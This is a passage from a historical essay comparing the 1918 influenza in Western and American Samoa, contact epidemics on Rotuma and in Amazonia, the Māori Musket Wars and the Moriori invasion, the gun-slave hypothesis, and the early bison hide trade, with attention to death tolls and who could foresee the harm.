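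The Talune reached Apia on 7 November with at least six passengers sick with influenza. The port health officer, Captain Atkinson, had everyone file past him while their names were checked against a list. The second officer got out of bed for the inspection and went back to bed afterwards. According to Atkinson, the ship's captain mentioned only colds and seasickness, and did not say that Fiji had quarantined the ship. The chief steward let slip that nobody had been allowed ashore at Suva, but Atkinson assumed the disease was in Suva rather than on the ship and asked no further questions. The historian McLane writes in *A blunder which amounts to a crime* that the captain told sick passengers and crew to hide their illness. The Samoan Epidemic Commission found only "a want of frankness" on board.

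Two passengers died within two days of landing, and within a week the disease was epidemic on Upolu, the island where Apia is located. Two days after the ship left Apia, 70 of the 85 Fijian labourers on board were ill, and 15 of them later died.

Atkinson had never done the job before and had no instructions. Apia had two sets of port regulations, but neither he nor his superior knew of either. An ordinance from the 1890s listed influenza as an infectious disease, while the German rules of 1913 left it out, and different departments followed different rules. The police had been enforcing the older ordinance for more than four years, so Atkinson could have found a legal basis for quarantine if he had looked for one.

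### The offer of help

Once the epidemic had spread, almost all Samoans were either ill or too frightened to help one another, and a small number of soldiers and European civilians did most of the nursing, feeding and burying. On 20 November John Poyer, the naval officer who governed American Samoa, sent a radiogram to the American consul in Apia. He expressed sympathy, wished a sick Mrs Mitchell a quick recovery, announced a five-day quarantine on vessels from Apia, and asked whether "we can be of any service or assistance". New Zealand's administrator, Colonel Robert Logan, later testified that he thought the offer of help was for Mrs Mitchell.

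The commission accepted that the message was ambiguous but thought Logan should have asked for help anyway. Pago Pago, the American port, was ten hours away by steamer and had at least three naval doctors and many trained orderlies. Instead, on 28 November, Logan cut off wireless contact with it. The commission thought he was probably angry that Poyer had refused to accept mail from Apia without quarantine. Logan said that his operator needed rest and that messages to Pago Pago took an hour and a half a day. The operator testified that they took no more than twenty minutes on average, and that closing the link had not shortened his hours.

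*Paradise Locked* (McLane, 2013) describes a clearer offer in December, when all the American medical staff volunteered to go to Western Samoa. The administration there never acknowledged it. NZHistory reports that survivors blamed Logan for rejecting American help. That fairly summarizes the result, but it is uncertain how much of the December offer reached him because the wireless was closed.

Doctors had no antibiotics or antiviral drugs in 1918, so the Americans could have helped mainly by organising nursing, food and water, all of which Western Samoa badly needed. A group of women who had been walking miles every day to carry food to the sick tried to open a hospital in Apia's market hall. The principal medical officer encouraged them, then changed his mind the next day and sent the patients home. When the head of a girls' school asked for food, Logan reportedly replied, "There is a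 dead horse at your gate, let them eat that", according to RNZ's *How NZ took influenza to Samoa, killing a fifth of its population* (2018). Seventy of the 104 girls were ill, and Logan had apparently mistaken those who were recovering for idlers. The commission also found that he visited villages, saw to the food supply and buried the dead himself.

### Poyer's quarantine

Poyer had no instructions from Washington about influenza, but he had read about it in newspapers that came by ship and in daily radio bulletins. At the end of October he ordered a quarantine on all traffic from outside the territory. Its first test was the steamer Sonoma, which arrived from San Francisco on 3 November, four days before the Talune reached Apia. There had been fourteen influenza cases and one death on board, and two passengers still had pneumonia. Medical staff isolated those two, kept travellers bound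 for Western Samoa in quarantine for five days with regular temperature checks, and let nobody else ashore.

By 23 November Poyer had closed the territory to vessels from Western Samoa. When Logan's boat arrived with mail for a waiting steamer, Poyer went out to meet it and, from two boat-lengths away, told the master that any landing would mean five days' quarantine. The boat went back without delivering the mail.

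Poyer had too few sailors to watch every beach, and anyone with a canoe could make the crossing. Samoan chiefs organised patrols around the islands and sent approaching boats to Pago Pago for quarantine. McLane considers their support indispensable, since one unnoticed landing could have defeated the quarantine. But the rules were stricter for Samoans. White residents of Pago Pago could spend their five days of isolation at home, while healthy Samoans had to spend theirs in the hospital. By January 1919, Samoans arriving from Apia had to quarantine for nine days, and other passengers for five.

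American Samoa reported no influenza deaths. According to *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008), the virus arrived in 1920, and even then no deaths from it were recorded. McLane thinks no one can know which strain arrived that year.

### Counting the dead

The commission counted 7,542 deaths in Western Samoa by 31 December 1918. Its report also gives a population of 30,738, but that is the number of people left after the epidemic. The population on 30 September had been 38,302, which makes the loss just under 20 percent. The commission thought that later deaths probably brought the total to 8,500:

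$$\frac{8{,}500}{38{,}302} \approx 0.22$$

Both figures are therefore right for the period they cover. McLane's "at least 24 percent" is harder to explain. Dividing the 7,542 deaths by the 30,738 survivors gives 24.5 percent, so some of the higher estimates may come from using the survivors as the denominator.

The commission's tables imply that about 30 percent of men, 22 percent of women and 11 percent of children died. Influenza mostly kills the very young and the old, but this strain was unusually dangerous to adults in their prime, who grew the food. Only seven of the 30 members of the Faipule, a council of chiefs, survived, according to RNZ.

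### What else differed between the two Samoas

American Samoa had about 8,000 people and very little trade. Three times as many foreign ships called at Apia as at Pago Pago, and European planters and shipping agents in Apia would have opposed delaying them. The American governors had left local chiefs in charge of most affairs, whereas German rule had weakened the chiefs in Western Samoa. Pago Pago's naval doctors also had practice with quarantine, though it had not always worked. In 1911 measles got through and killed 24 of every 1,000 people on the main island.

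These differences make it doubtful that Logan could have copied Poyer's system in full, but they don't plausibly explain, without quarantine, why nobody died in American Samoa. Ancestry, diet and climate were much the same in both territories, and the virus never reached American Samoa.

McLeod and colleagues compared eleven places in the South Pacific. They classed quarantine as strict only if officials monitored everyone on board a ship for at least a day before letting anyone off. Some of their figures are below.

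| Place | Border control | Influenza arrived | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict | 1920 | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict | August 1919 | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, imposed by Australia | July 1921 | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | None that was systematic | October 1918 | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Partial | November 1918 | 52 |
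| Tahiti | Partial | November 1918 | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | November 1918 | 220 |

The partial quarantines in Fiji and Tahiti, which released passengers without symptoms, failed to keep the disease out. Holding the Talune at Apia on the same terms as at Suva might therefore have achieved little. The places that delayed the virus had lower death rates when it arrived, possibly because it had become milder, though McLeod and colleagues found no good evidence for that or any other explanation. New Zealand let the virus in during the worst period and still had a far lower death rate than Western Samoa, so quarantine can't explain all the variation in death rates.

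### Blame and apology

The commission criticised people at every stage. It thought the ship's bill of health should have mentioned the epidemic in Auckland, and that the captain and Atkinson had failed in their duty. But it acknowledged that New Zealand was preoccupied with its own epidemic and that criticism is easy in hindsight.

Neither London nor Washington had sent official warnings to its Pacific territories, so Poyer acted on public information. His response is strong evidence that other officials could have foreseen the danger. On the scale of knowledge introduced earlier, the failures in Auckland and at the port were mostly "foreseeable but ignored". Closing the wireless link is harder to excuse, because by then Logan knew how many people were dying.

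The epidemic did lasting damage to New Zealand's rule. It was the first complaint in a petition that the Mau, the Samoan independence movement, sent to George V in 1929. Western Samoa became independent in 1962. In 2002 New Zealand's prime minister, Helen Clark, formally apologised for the early administration, including the shooting of unarmed protesters in 1929. In *Address to state luncheon, Samoa* (2002), Clark called the epidemic "preventable" and expressed regret for the authorities' "decision" to let a ship with influenza on board dock in Apia. That wording suggests officials knew about the influenza, whereas the commission described an officer who failed to find out. Samoa's prime minister implied in reply that no apology was needed, because the two countries' Treaty of Friendship had settled the matter, according to RNZ's *Mixed reaction in Samoa to NZ government apology* (2002).

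### Why small populations have rare but severe epidemics

*Differential Mortality Rates by Ethnicity in 3 Influenza Pandemics Over a Century* (Wilson, Telfar Barnard and colleagues, 2012) also cites an estimate that Samoans died from the virus at 16.5 times the rate of the Europeans living among them. Long isolation is probably a large part of the reason. The mechanism is clearest with measles, because survivors are immune for life.

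Each person with measles infects the next about twelve days later, so the virus needs an unbroken chain of at least 30 cases to persist for a year, each in someone who has never had it. A village of 180 people might have only eight births a year, so the virus soon runs out of people to infect and disappears. Children born afterwards have no immunity, and once the last survivors have died, nobody in the village is immune. The next traveller with measles can then infect people of every age at once.

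In 1957 the statistician Maurice Bartlett compared measles records from 19 towns in England and Wales and found that cities of more than about 250,000 people always had some cases. In places with roughly 10,000 to 250,000 people, measles came in regular epidemics and disappeared in between. Smaller places had outbreaks only when someone brought the virus in. Later estimates put the population needed to sustain measles at 300,000 to 500,000. These thresholds are approximate because population density and travel also matter.

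Western Samoa, with 38,000 people, was well below the top threshold, and most Amazonian societies are far below the lowest. The same process made smallpox so destructive in Mexico, but it can repeat. A people can recover from a virgin-soil epidemic, lose its immunity over a lifetime and become vulnerable to another.

Regular contact eventually makes the disease less deadly. *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* (Penman, Gupta and Shanks, 2016) uses a mathematical model of islands that lost 20 to 70 percent of their people in one disaster and never suffered another like it. When many people are already immune, those catching the disease for the first time are mostly children, who tend to survive better, and fewer people are ill at once. In the model, this immunity could reproduce the islands' history without any genetic change. Genetic change could reproduce it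 only if protective genes were already common before the diseases arrived, which Penman and colleagues consider unlikely.

Isolation postpones the danger of epidemics but does not remove it. Niue and New Guinea escaped the 1918 influenza pandemic but had deadly influenza epidemics decades later, some caused by viruses that were mild elsewhere.

### Measles on Rotuma

Rotuma, a remote island in Fiji, had about 2,400 people and no history of measles. After an outbreak killed more than a fifth of Indigenous Fijians in 1875, the government posted a medical officer on Rotuma to check new arrivals for disease. On 29 January 1911, two people with measles landed while the officer was away. Nearly 13 percent of the islanders died.

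The death records show two waves, the first from measles alone and the second from measles with severe diarrhoea. Measles temporarily weakens the immune system, and *Extreme mortality during a historical measles outbreak on Rotuma* (Cant, Shanks and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this could explain the pattern by fitting three models to the daily deaths. In the first model, measles caused every death. In the second, an unfamiliar gut infection arrived on the same boat and killed people whose immune systems measles had weakened. In the third, people with weakened immune systems reacted badly to microbes that were already common on the island and normally harmless.

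All three models matched the overall death curve about equally well, but they implied different fatality rates for measles. If measles caused every death directly, it must have killed 13.9 percent of the people it infected. With immune suppression in the model, the figure fell to 2.8 percent, close to modern rates in poor countries. Cant and colleagues therefore argue that the virus was no deadlier on Rotuma than elsewhere, and that so many islanders died because of what followed the first infection.

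That is a reasonable inference, but the second illness remains hypothetical. Nobody has identified a microbe, and in the second model the illness has to kill about 60 percent of the people who catch it while their immunity is low. The study also cannot measure how many people died because their families were too sick to look after them.

Measles can still cause serious harm in the Pacific where vaccination lapses. Samoa had 5,707 cases and 83 deaths in 2019, when its vaccination rate had fallen to 31 percent. About 1.5 percent of recorded patients died, a far smaller share than in Rotuma, although hospitals treated 1,868 of the Samoan patients.

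### Epidemics after contact in Amazonia

Some Amazonian peoples first had lasting contact with outsiders only in the twentieth century, so there are records of the epidemics that followed. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) collected reports of 117 epidemics that killed more than 11,000 people in 59 Indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008. Measles, influenza and malaria made up three-quarters of the recorded causes.

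On average an epidemic killed 25 percent of the population per year, but the range ran from under 1 percent to 97 percent. The median outbreak struck a group of 180 people and killed 32 of them. To see how the danger changed, Walker and colleagues fitted a curve to the death rate $m$ in an epidemic $t$ years after a group's first lasting peaceful contact with outsiders:

$$m(t) = 0.26\,e^{-0.036t}$$

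| Years after contact | Calculation | Predicted death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 × 1 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.26 × 0.487 | 12.7% |
| 100 | 0.26 × 0.027 | 0.7% |

The predicted rate halves about every 19 years. The curve is a poor guide to any single epidemic, though, because time since contact accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in death rates ($R^2 = 0.19$). The figure for 100 years is also an extrapolation, since the latest epidemic in the data came 88 years after contact. The decline was much steeper among the Kayapó of Brazil, the only people with enough records to follow separately, but that estimate is based on eleven epidemics.

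Death rates also fell over time, regardless of when contact had taken place. A second model gives a death rate of 24 percent for a contact in 1963 and 10 percent for one in 2015. Growing immunity, vaccination and better medical care could all have contributed, but the data are not enough to separate their effects. The evidence for recent decades is limited. All four epidemics recorded after 2000 killed fewer than 5 percent of people, but two were hepatitis, probably of a type that is rarely fatal. Some deadly missionary contacts, such as those with the Zuruahã in 1978 and the Zo'é in 1982, are missing from the data because nobody documented them well enough.

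### What constant care achieved

Kim Hill reached several groups within weeks of their first peaceful contact. In the study, he and his two co-authors describe what happened when outsiders provided care and when they stopped.

In 1978 missionaries and anthropologists met a band of 25 Northern Ache in Paraguay. They fed the sick and injected antibiotics when chest infections turned into pneumonia. One of the 25 died. The following year a missionary family contacted 35 Ache at Puerto Barra and stayed. None of the 35 died from diseases brought by contact.

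The Yora of Peru also had good care from missionaries for up to six months. Then the missionaries went on leave, and dozens of people died within a few weeks. In another Ache community in 1975, many people died when missionaries took a holiday after nursing them for a year.

These cases are few and small, most lack precise counts, and the researchers who report them favour planned contact. Still, the Yora had the same genes and the same lack of earlier exposure before and after the missionaries left. Unless an especially dangerous infection arrived just then, the loss of food and treatment is the obvious explanation for the change in their death rate. Walker and colleagues conclude that a prepared team can bring deaths close to zero if it gives round-the-clock treatment and stays for years.

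### Collapse and recovery

Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, used censuses of Brazil's 238 contacted Indigenous societies to study how the populations of surviving groups changed. The 22 societies with earlier estimates had once been, on average, 5.5 times as large as they were at contact. Populations usually fell further after contact, by an average of 43 percent among 24 groups with good counts.

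Most surviving groups were growing again within ten years, often by 3 to 4 percent a year. At 3 percent, a group that lost 43 percent of its people needs about 19 years to return to its size at contact. If the group had once been 5.5 times as large as it was at contact, it needs about 77 years to regain that earlier size.

Some of the growth came from groups merging or taking in newcomers rather than from births. The larger problem is that only surviving groups have later censuses. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that about 75 percent of Brazil's known Indigenous societies died out after colonisation. Their encouraging finding that about 100 people can be enough for a recovery doesn't mean that most groups of that size recovered. Groups that recovered also needed enough land to live on.

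### Whether to make contact

Walker and colleagues count more than 50 societies in Amazonia that still live in isolation. Since the late 1980s, Brazil's general policy has been to leave such groups alone, protect their territory and initiate contact only in an emergency. Supporters point out that many of these groups deliberately avoid outsiders, that nobody can ask for their consent before contact, and that a government can't undo a contact that goes badly.

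Walker and colleagues reply that contact happens anyway. Loggers, miners and drug traffickers enter the forest without doctors or any interest in the people they meet, and infections can also spread through neighbouring villages. Hamilton and colleagues found that populations were much larger before peaceful contact, which fits this argument because it suggests that avoiding outsiders had not kept those groups safe. Violence and loss of land may also explain part of that decline.

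The disagreement depends largely on what governments can be relied on to do. If a state can keep intruders out, leaving people alone spares them the infection and the disruption. If it can't, a planned meeting with doctors is safer than a chance meeting with a logger. But planned contact also depends on the state, and for longer. The Yora deaths followed a gap in care of only weeks, and a government health service would have to avoid such gaps through decades of elections and budget cuts. Walker and colleagues themselves describe health care in remote parts of the Amazon as underfunded.

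In November 2026, an isolated group of Awá, a people of the eastern Amazon, tested Brazil's no-contact policy when they came out of the forest near Tawari, a village in the state of Maranhão where another Indigenous people, the Guajajara, live. The encounter began on 16 November, and the government took protective measures out of concern for the group's health and its forest, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Encounter with Brazil Indigenous people raises concerns over their safety* (2026). The Awá accepted food from villagers, and The Brazilian Report's *Isolated Awá leave the forest, testing Brazil's no-contact policy* (2026) describes this as the first such event in decades.

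*Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food* (Rao, 2026) attributes the request to the likely effects of deforestation. *As florestas já não protegem os povos isolados?* (Pinto de Melo, 2026) similarly argues that the conditions that let the Awá live as they chose for centuries are disappearing. If so, people clearing the forest had already harmed the group without meeting it. A rule against seeking contact gives officials little guidance when hungry people come to a village themselves, and coming for food brings them close to people who may be carrying influenza.

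## Muskets and war among Māori in the early nineteenth century

Between about 1818 and 1840, Māori tribes fought one another across New Zealand with guns they had bought from European ships. Perhaps 20,000 people died in these conflicts, usually called the Musket Wars. Unlike the influenza that spread through Apia, muskets did harm when people decided to fire them, and nearly all of those people and their victims were Māori. Any harm the traders did therefore depended on other people's choices. The traders mostly wanted flax, timber and food, and Britain did not govern New Zealand until 1840.

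### War before muskets

Māori had long fought rival kin groups, as an iwi (a tribe) or a hapū (a smaller group within an iwi). War was an accepted way to obtain utu, the repayment that restores balance after an injury or insult, and victory raised a group's mana, or standing. NZHistory describes these wars as often ritualised, with relatively few deaths.

Before Māori had muskets, warriors fought hand to hand with clubs of wood and stone, and the need for food kept campaigns short. Keane explains in *Musket wars* that ritual rules required men to grow the kūmara, or sweet potato, so they could fight for only part of the year. Nobody counted the dead, however, and according to tradition, some of these battles were very large. At Hingakākā, in the Waikato region, two alliances supposedly fielded 16,000 warriors between them.

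The first guns made little difference. In 1807 or 1808, Ngāpuhi, an iwi from the far north, took a few to Moremonui, where their rivals Ngāti Whātua ambushed them. According to RNZ's *The Musket Wars*, the Ngāti Whātua leader told his men to drop to the ground when Ngāpuhi fired. They then closed in before Ngāpuhi could reload. Hongi Hika, a Ngāpuhi man, escaped by hiding in a swamp, but two of his brothers died. He now had a defeat to avenge, and he later became convinced that muskets would work if he had enough of them.

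### Where the guns came from

European ships visited the Bay of Islands, in Ngāpuhi territory, more than any other New Zealand port. *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper 2022) finds that this gave Ngāpuhi a near monopoly on the early gun trade. Most of the muskets came from Birmingham by way of Sydney, whose merchants depended heavily on New Zealand. In 1830, whale and seal products from New Zealand waters made up 42 percent of the value of Sydney's exports.

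Guns were expensive and usually of poor quality. In 1820 a musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, according to Keane. Bentley (1997), in *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners*, argues that traders sold poor weapons because buyers would soon need replacements.

Missionaries settled at the Bay of Islands in 1814 under Hongi's protection. They angered him by refusing to sell or even repair muskets, but their presence made the harbour seem safe and attracted more ships, which unintentionally helped the gun trade grow. Ballara's biography *Hongi Hika* (1990) concludes that the missionaries served Hongi's purposes in this way.

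### Hongi Hika's journey, 1820 to 1821

In 1820 Hongi sailed to England with the missionary Thomas Kendall and a young chief called Waikato. He helped a Cambridge professor compile a Māori dictionary and met George IV, who gave him presents, including a suit of armour. Hongi was more interested in guns, and on the way home he exchanged most of the presents in Sydney for 300 muskets, according to NZHistory's *Hongi Hika*. Observers on a British naval ship had put the number of muskets among Ngāpuhi at the Bay of Islands at only 500 in 1820. If both figures are right, this exchange increased the stock by more than half.

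Te Hīnaki, a Ngāti Pāoa chief from what is now Auckland, was in Sydney at the same time as Hongi. According to a biography on Te Ara (2009), New Zealand's online encyclopedia, Hongi had just learned that his son-in-law had died fighting Te Hīnaki's side, and he spoke openly of attacking when he got home. In September 1821 Hongi took Te Hīnaki's pā (fortified village) and killed him.

The following year about 3,000 Ngāpuhi attacked Mātakitaki, where some 5,000 Waikato people had taken shelter. Gunfire from across the river caused a panic, a bridge over a deep ditch collapsed, and the crowd trampled or smothered many of those who fell. As many as 1,500 people may have died. Ballara writes that the muskets were often faulty and that fear of them contributed greatly to Ngāpuhi victories. That advantage could last only until their opponents got used to gunfire.

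### How the arms race worked

Ngāpuhi used the labour of captives from one raid to get guns for the next. In 1818 Hongi's war party destroyed 50 villages and brought back about 2,000 captives, whom Ngāpuhi put to work dressing flax and growing potatoes. Buyers on ships traded muskets and powder for the produce. With more guns, Ngāpuhi could raid more widely, and in 1821 they captured another 2,000 people. The buyers had no use for captives, but their demand for flax and food made captives valuable as a way to get guns. The pressure to sell also harmed free people. Ballara cites accounts that some of Hongi's own people starved while others were still selling pork and potatoes.

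Neighbours then had to arm, whether or not they wanted a war. Te Hīnaki had been so afraid of Hongi that he traded 50 spars, the long timbers used for ships' masts, for one musket, according to the Dictionary of NZ Biography's *Te Hinaki*. Some groups sold human heads. Māori preserved the tattooed heads of relatives and enemies, and European collectors and museums wanted them so much that traders offered one musket for two heads. RNZ reports that captors tattooed and killed hundreds of people to sell their heads.

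Groups that fell behind in acquiring muskets often had to flee, and they spread the war to places Ngāpuhi never attacked. In the early 1820s, Waikato tribes drove Ngāti Toa from Kāwhia, on the west coast. Ngāti Toa's leader, Te Rauparaha, took them south, gathered allies from the Taranaki region, seized land near present-day Wellington and went on to invade the South Island. Ngāi Tahu, the people he attacked there, also got muskets and became much harder to defeat.

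Easy victories ended once most groups had guns. Māori also redesigned their pā, adding trenches and firing positions behind the inner fence. Keane notes that once a tribe had enough muskets, it could stop buying them in large numbers and return to normal production. Exhaustion, disease and the spread of Christianity also helped end the wars.

The danger therefore depended most on how unevenly guns were spread, and the total number in the country was a poor measure of it. Hongi's most destructive campaigns, from 1821 to 1825, began with perhaps a thousand muskets. Hepburn-Roper found that Sydney merchants shipped more than 18,000 to New Zealand in the 1830s, when the fighting died down.

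### How many people died or fled

Most estimates of the total are close to 20,000 deaths, but Chapple (2019), in *Ongoing endeavour to establish NZ's 1769 population*, found that the estimates have no coherent method, cover different periods and rarely define which deaths they include. Where he could roughly compare them, they ranged from 300 to 2,000 deaths a year, which would be 9,000 to 60,000 over thirty years.

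Reported deaths in single battles vary just as much. Some accounts say that 1,000 Ngāti Whātua died at Te Ika-a-ranganui in 1825, when Hongi avenged Moremonui, but Hongi himself put the number at 100.

The size of the population is also uncertain. The usual figure of 100,000 Māori in 1769 comes from a guess by a naturalist on James Cook's second voyage, and Chapple thinks 200,000 or more is possible. Twenty thousand deaths would be a fifth of the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one.

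The demographers Ian Pool and Tahu Kukutai, writing in Te Ara's *Taupori Māori*, argue that disease mattered more than war. They estimate that 4,000 Māori died each year from all causes between 1810 and 1840, perhaps 700 of them directly or indirectly because of war. This comparison makes war look less important than it was, because most of the 4,000 would have died anyway. Pool and Kukutai put life expectancy before contact at about 30 years, so a stable population of 100,000 would have had about this many deaths a year:

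$$\frac{100{,}000}{30} \approx 3{,}300$$

That leaves about 700 extra deaths, the same as their estimate for war. The match is partly luck, since the population was shrinking and earlier wars had killed people too. Still, it suggests that either war caused a large share of the extra deaths in this period or the total of 4,000 is too low. Deaths from war and disease are also hard to separate, because war parties and refugees probably spread infections.

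The wars displaced more people than they killed. RNZ gives an estimate of 50,000 people killed, injured, enslaved or forced to move, and Bentley counts forty major migrations. The land around Auckland was mostly empty from 1825 to 1835. British settlers later bought land in places such as New Plymouth while some of its owners were still away, which led to further wars.

### The Chatham Islands, 1835

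By the early 1830s many Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama from northern Taranaki were living around Wellington Harbour as allies of Te Rauparaha. As more people fled south to escape Waikato attacks, the allies began to fight over land and resources. In 1835 the two groups seized a European ship, the Lord Rodney. In two voyages it took about 900 of them to the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres to the east.

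The islands belonged to the Moriori, a Polynesian people who had lived there in isolation for centuries. They followed a law against killing that they traced to an ancestor, Nunuku-whenua. When the newcomers began to claim the land, Moriori met to discuss whether to resist and decided to keep the law. The invaders killed roughly 200 to 300 of them and enslaved the rest.

Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863. Only 101 Moriori were still alive in 1862, so there must have been about 1,660 before the invasion. Chapple's figure of more than two people per square kilometre gives a total above 1,900. By either count, the population fell by about 94 percent in less than thirty years. Most of the deaths came after the first attacks, in slavery and from introduced diseases. Sealers and whalers had already brought at least one serious epidemic before 1835.

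Muskets were a remote cause of this catastrophe. The invaders hardly needed them against people who had decided not to fight. Guns mattered earlier, when they helped drive the two groups out of Taranaki, and a European ship then made the crossing possible. For the men who had sold muskets in Sydney or the Bay of Islands, the Moriori deaths were a distant side effect. For the invaders, conquest and enslavement were the plan. (The two groups later fought each other, partly over access to visiting whalers.)

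### Muskets, potatoes or old quarrels

An older school of historians saw the wars as part of a "fatal impact", in which European technology overwhelmed Māori society. In *Taua* (2003), Angela Ballara argued that Māori went to war for their own reasons and would have done so without muskets, and that muskets only made the fighting more destructive. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* also cites Tom Brooking's doubts about the musket, which was slow to reload and unreliable beyond about 50 metres.

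James Belich attributes much of the warfare to the potato. It produced more food per hectare than kūmara, and women and slaves could grow it, which left men free to fight for longer. War parties could also carry potatoes on distant campaigns. Europeans introduced potatoes as well as muskets, so outside contact is just as important in Belich's argument. Māori also traded potatoes for muskets. Belich argues that the wars began when some Māori had muskets and potatoes, and stopped when everyone had them.

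Ballara is convincing about motives. Hongi named his muskets after Ngāpuhi defeats and almost never occupied the land of people he had beaten, which makes sense if he wanted utu rather than territory. Custom could also stop the fighting, as it did after Mātakitaki, when Ngāpuhi released several high-ranking women and a marriage confirmed the peace.

The claim that the same wars would have happened without muskets is less convincing. Old grievances explain why people fought, but not why Ngāpuhi could suddenly attack people hundreds of kilometres away, or why their advantage faded as others armed. Imported muskets largely explain how far the fighting spread. Māori at the time also treated muskets as unusually deadly. When two branches of Ngāpuhi fought in 1819, they used traditional weapons, despite having guns, because they were close relatives and wanted to avoid heavy losses. Ballara's own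 biography of Hongi describes his new muskets as starting an arms race that affected most of the country for two decades.

### The gun-slave hypothesis in West Africa

Similar arms races happened elsewhere. The American Historical Association describes David Silverman's research on one that began after the Iroquois acquired Dutch flintlocks in the 1630s. West Africa is the case scholars have studied most closely with statistics. The "gun-slave hypothesis" holds that imported guns helped African states and raiders capture people, whom they sold for more guns. A state without guns was in danger, and it could buy them mainly by selling captives. The economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn called this a prisoners' dilemma, in which arming is each side's best choice whatever the other does, although both would be safer if neither armed. Sceptics reply, much as Ballara does for New Zealand, that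 African rulers had their own reasons for war and that captives were a by-product.

Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, tested the idea with annual figures from 1699 to 1807. He compared British gunpowder exports to Africa with the number of captives that British ships bought there. He used gunpowder because the customs records did not list guns separately. The model estimates a long-run relationship between the two and then asks what happened in the year after powder exports rose above it:

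$$\Delta \ln S_t = \alpha\, e_{t-1} + \text{other terms}$$

Here $S_t$ is the number of captives bought in year $t$, and $e_{t-1}$ is the excess of gunpowder the year before, measured in logarithms. Whatley estimated $\alpha$ at 0.15 in a version of the model that allowed for competition from other European traders, so 10 percent too much powder led to about 1.5 percent more captives a year later. The result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance ($p = 0.053$). More captives also attracted more gunpowder for another two or three years, which completes the cycle.

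Whatley then repeated the test with 17 other imports in place of gunpowder. Most did not have the same effect, but glass, some textiles and miscellaneous manufactures did, so part of the gunpowder result may reflect a general growth in trade. He also reports that a 1 percent increase in gunpowder imports raised slave exports by an average of 50 percent over five years, which is implausibly large. The model measures proportional changes, so the figure probably means 0.5 percent, which is close to his simpler estimates. The test supports the idea of a cycle but does not show how much of the slave trade it explains.

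European buyers in West Africa wanted the captives themselves. Their business depended on enslavement, so they intended it if intent is judged by whether a plan needs the harm. Most traders in New Zealand wanted only what captives produced, and would have bought flax just as willingly from free people.

### What the traders knew

The earliest musket sales in New Zealand probably belong under "foreseeable but ignored" on the four levels of knowledge. Sailors knew what muskets did, but a handful of unreliable ones gave little sign of the wars that followed. By the early 1820s most regular traders must have foreseen the killing and accepted it. Hongi had announced his next war in the town where he bought his guns, and missionaries living beside the main market refused to sell any. In 1834, after more than a decade of war, the British naval ship HMS Buffalo still traded 230 military guns to Ngāpuhi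 for timber.

The authorities in Sydney could have restricted the whole musket trade. They banned the trade in preserved heads in the 1830s, but muskets continued to leave the port by the thousand. A trader could reasonably justify a single sale by saying that some buyers needed guns for defence and that the next ship would sell them anyway, but this argument doesn't apply to authorities who could restrict every sale.

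Some Europeans intended the harm rather than just accepting it. A dealer who ordered a head from a living captive intended that person's death. In 1830 Captain John Stewart carried a Ngāti Toa war party on the brig Elizabeth to Akaroa, in the South Island, to attack Ngāi Tahu. The party captured a Ngāi Tahu chief there with his wife and daughter, and later tortured and killed him.

People selling muskets in 1821 could have predicted that well-armed tribes would drive others from their land and that those displaced would have to find somewhere else to live, though not what would happen to the Moriori in 1835.

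## The loss of the bison on the Great Plains

Between about 1871 and 1883, commercial hunters killed almost all the wild bison left on the Great Plains of the United States. Many of the hides went to Europe, where tanners made them into shoe soles and belts that drove factory machines. Like the ships' crews who bought flax and potatoes from Māori, the buyers wanted a product and did not intend to hurt anyone. But the trade destroyed the main food source of many Plains nations.

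### What bison supplied

People had hunted bison on the Plains for at least 10,000 years. *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2024) measures how losing the bison affected the nations that relied on them. These nations ate the meat and marrow, and made the hides into clothes, blankets and shelter, the bones into tools and the stomachs into bags. They mixed dried meat with fat and berries to make pemmican, which kept for years and fed them during shortages. Their people were among the tallest in the world, which suggests they ate well as children.

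Plains nations depended on bison to different degrees, even where the herds were large. The Mandan, in what is now North Dakota, lived mostly by farming and traded for bison meat. Nations such as the Lakota and the Comanche relied on the hunt, and in the late 1860s they and several others signed treaties with the United States to protect it. They gave up large territories in return for payments, public services and the exclusive right to hunt the herds on the land they kept.

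Historical bison populations are estimates, because nobody counted the animals. Taylor (2011), in *Buffalo Hunt*, puts the original population at 25 to 30 million, based on how many animals the land could feed. By 1830 settlers had largely eliminated bison east of the Mississippi, and estimates for about 1865 range from 10 to 15 million. Feir and colleagues, citing Taylor, put the population before the final collapse at about 8 million.

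Taylor estimates that hunters killed almost 9 million bison for the hides exported between 1871 and 1883. A herd that began at 8 million could have supplied that many because it kept breeding. For a herd of 15 million to disappear, at least 6 million more bison would have had to die, and hunting for food, winter robes and American tanneries could have caused several million of those deaths. Both starting figures are therefore possible, but the lower one requires fewer unrecorded deaths.

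### How the hides became worth taking

Until 1871, the bison's habits limited the trade, as Taylor (2007) explains in an earlier draft of *Buffalo Hunt*. Buyers wanted robes (hides with the thick winter hair still on), and hunters could get good ones for only about three months of the year. In those months the bison split into groups of 60 to 100 and sheltered in small river valleys. In summer they gathered in huge herds on the open plains, where they were easy to shoot, but their coats were too thin to sell and the meat was hard to get to market.

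In 1870 or 1871, tanners in England and Germany found a cheap way to turn any bison hide into useful leather. The London Times reported in August 1872 that New York tanners had tried and failed to soften the hides, but that a few bales sent to England sold at once and brought an order for 10,000 more. The news surprised even professional hunters. George Brown hunted bison for meat, and when men at a Kansas fort told him to take only the skins, he asked what the devil he would do with them. They gave him the name of a dealer who would pay by cheque.

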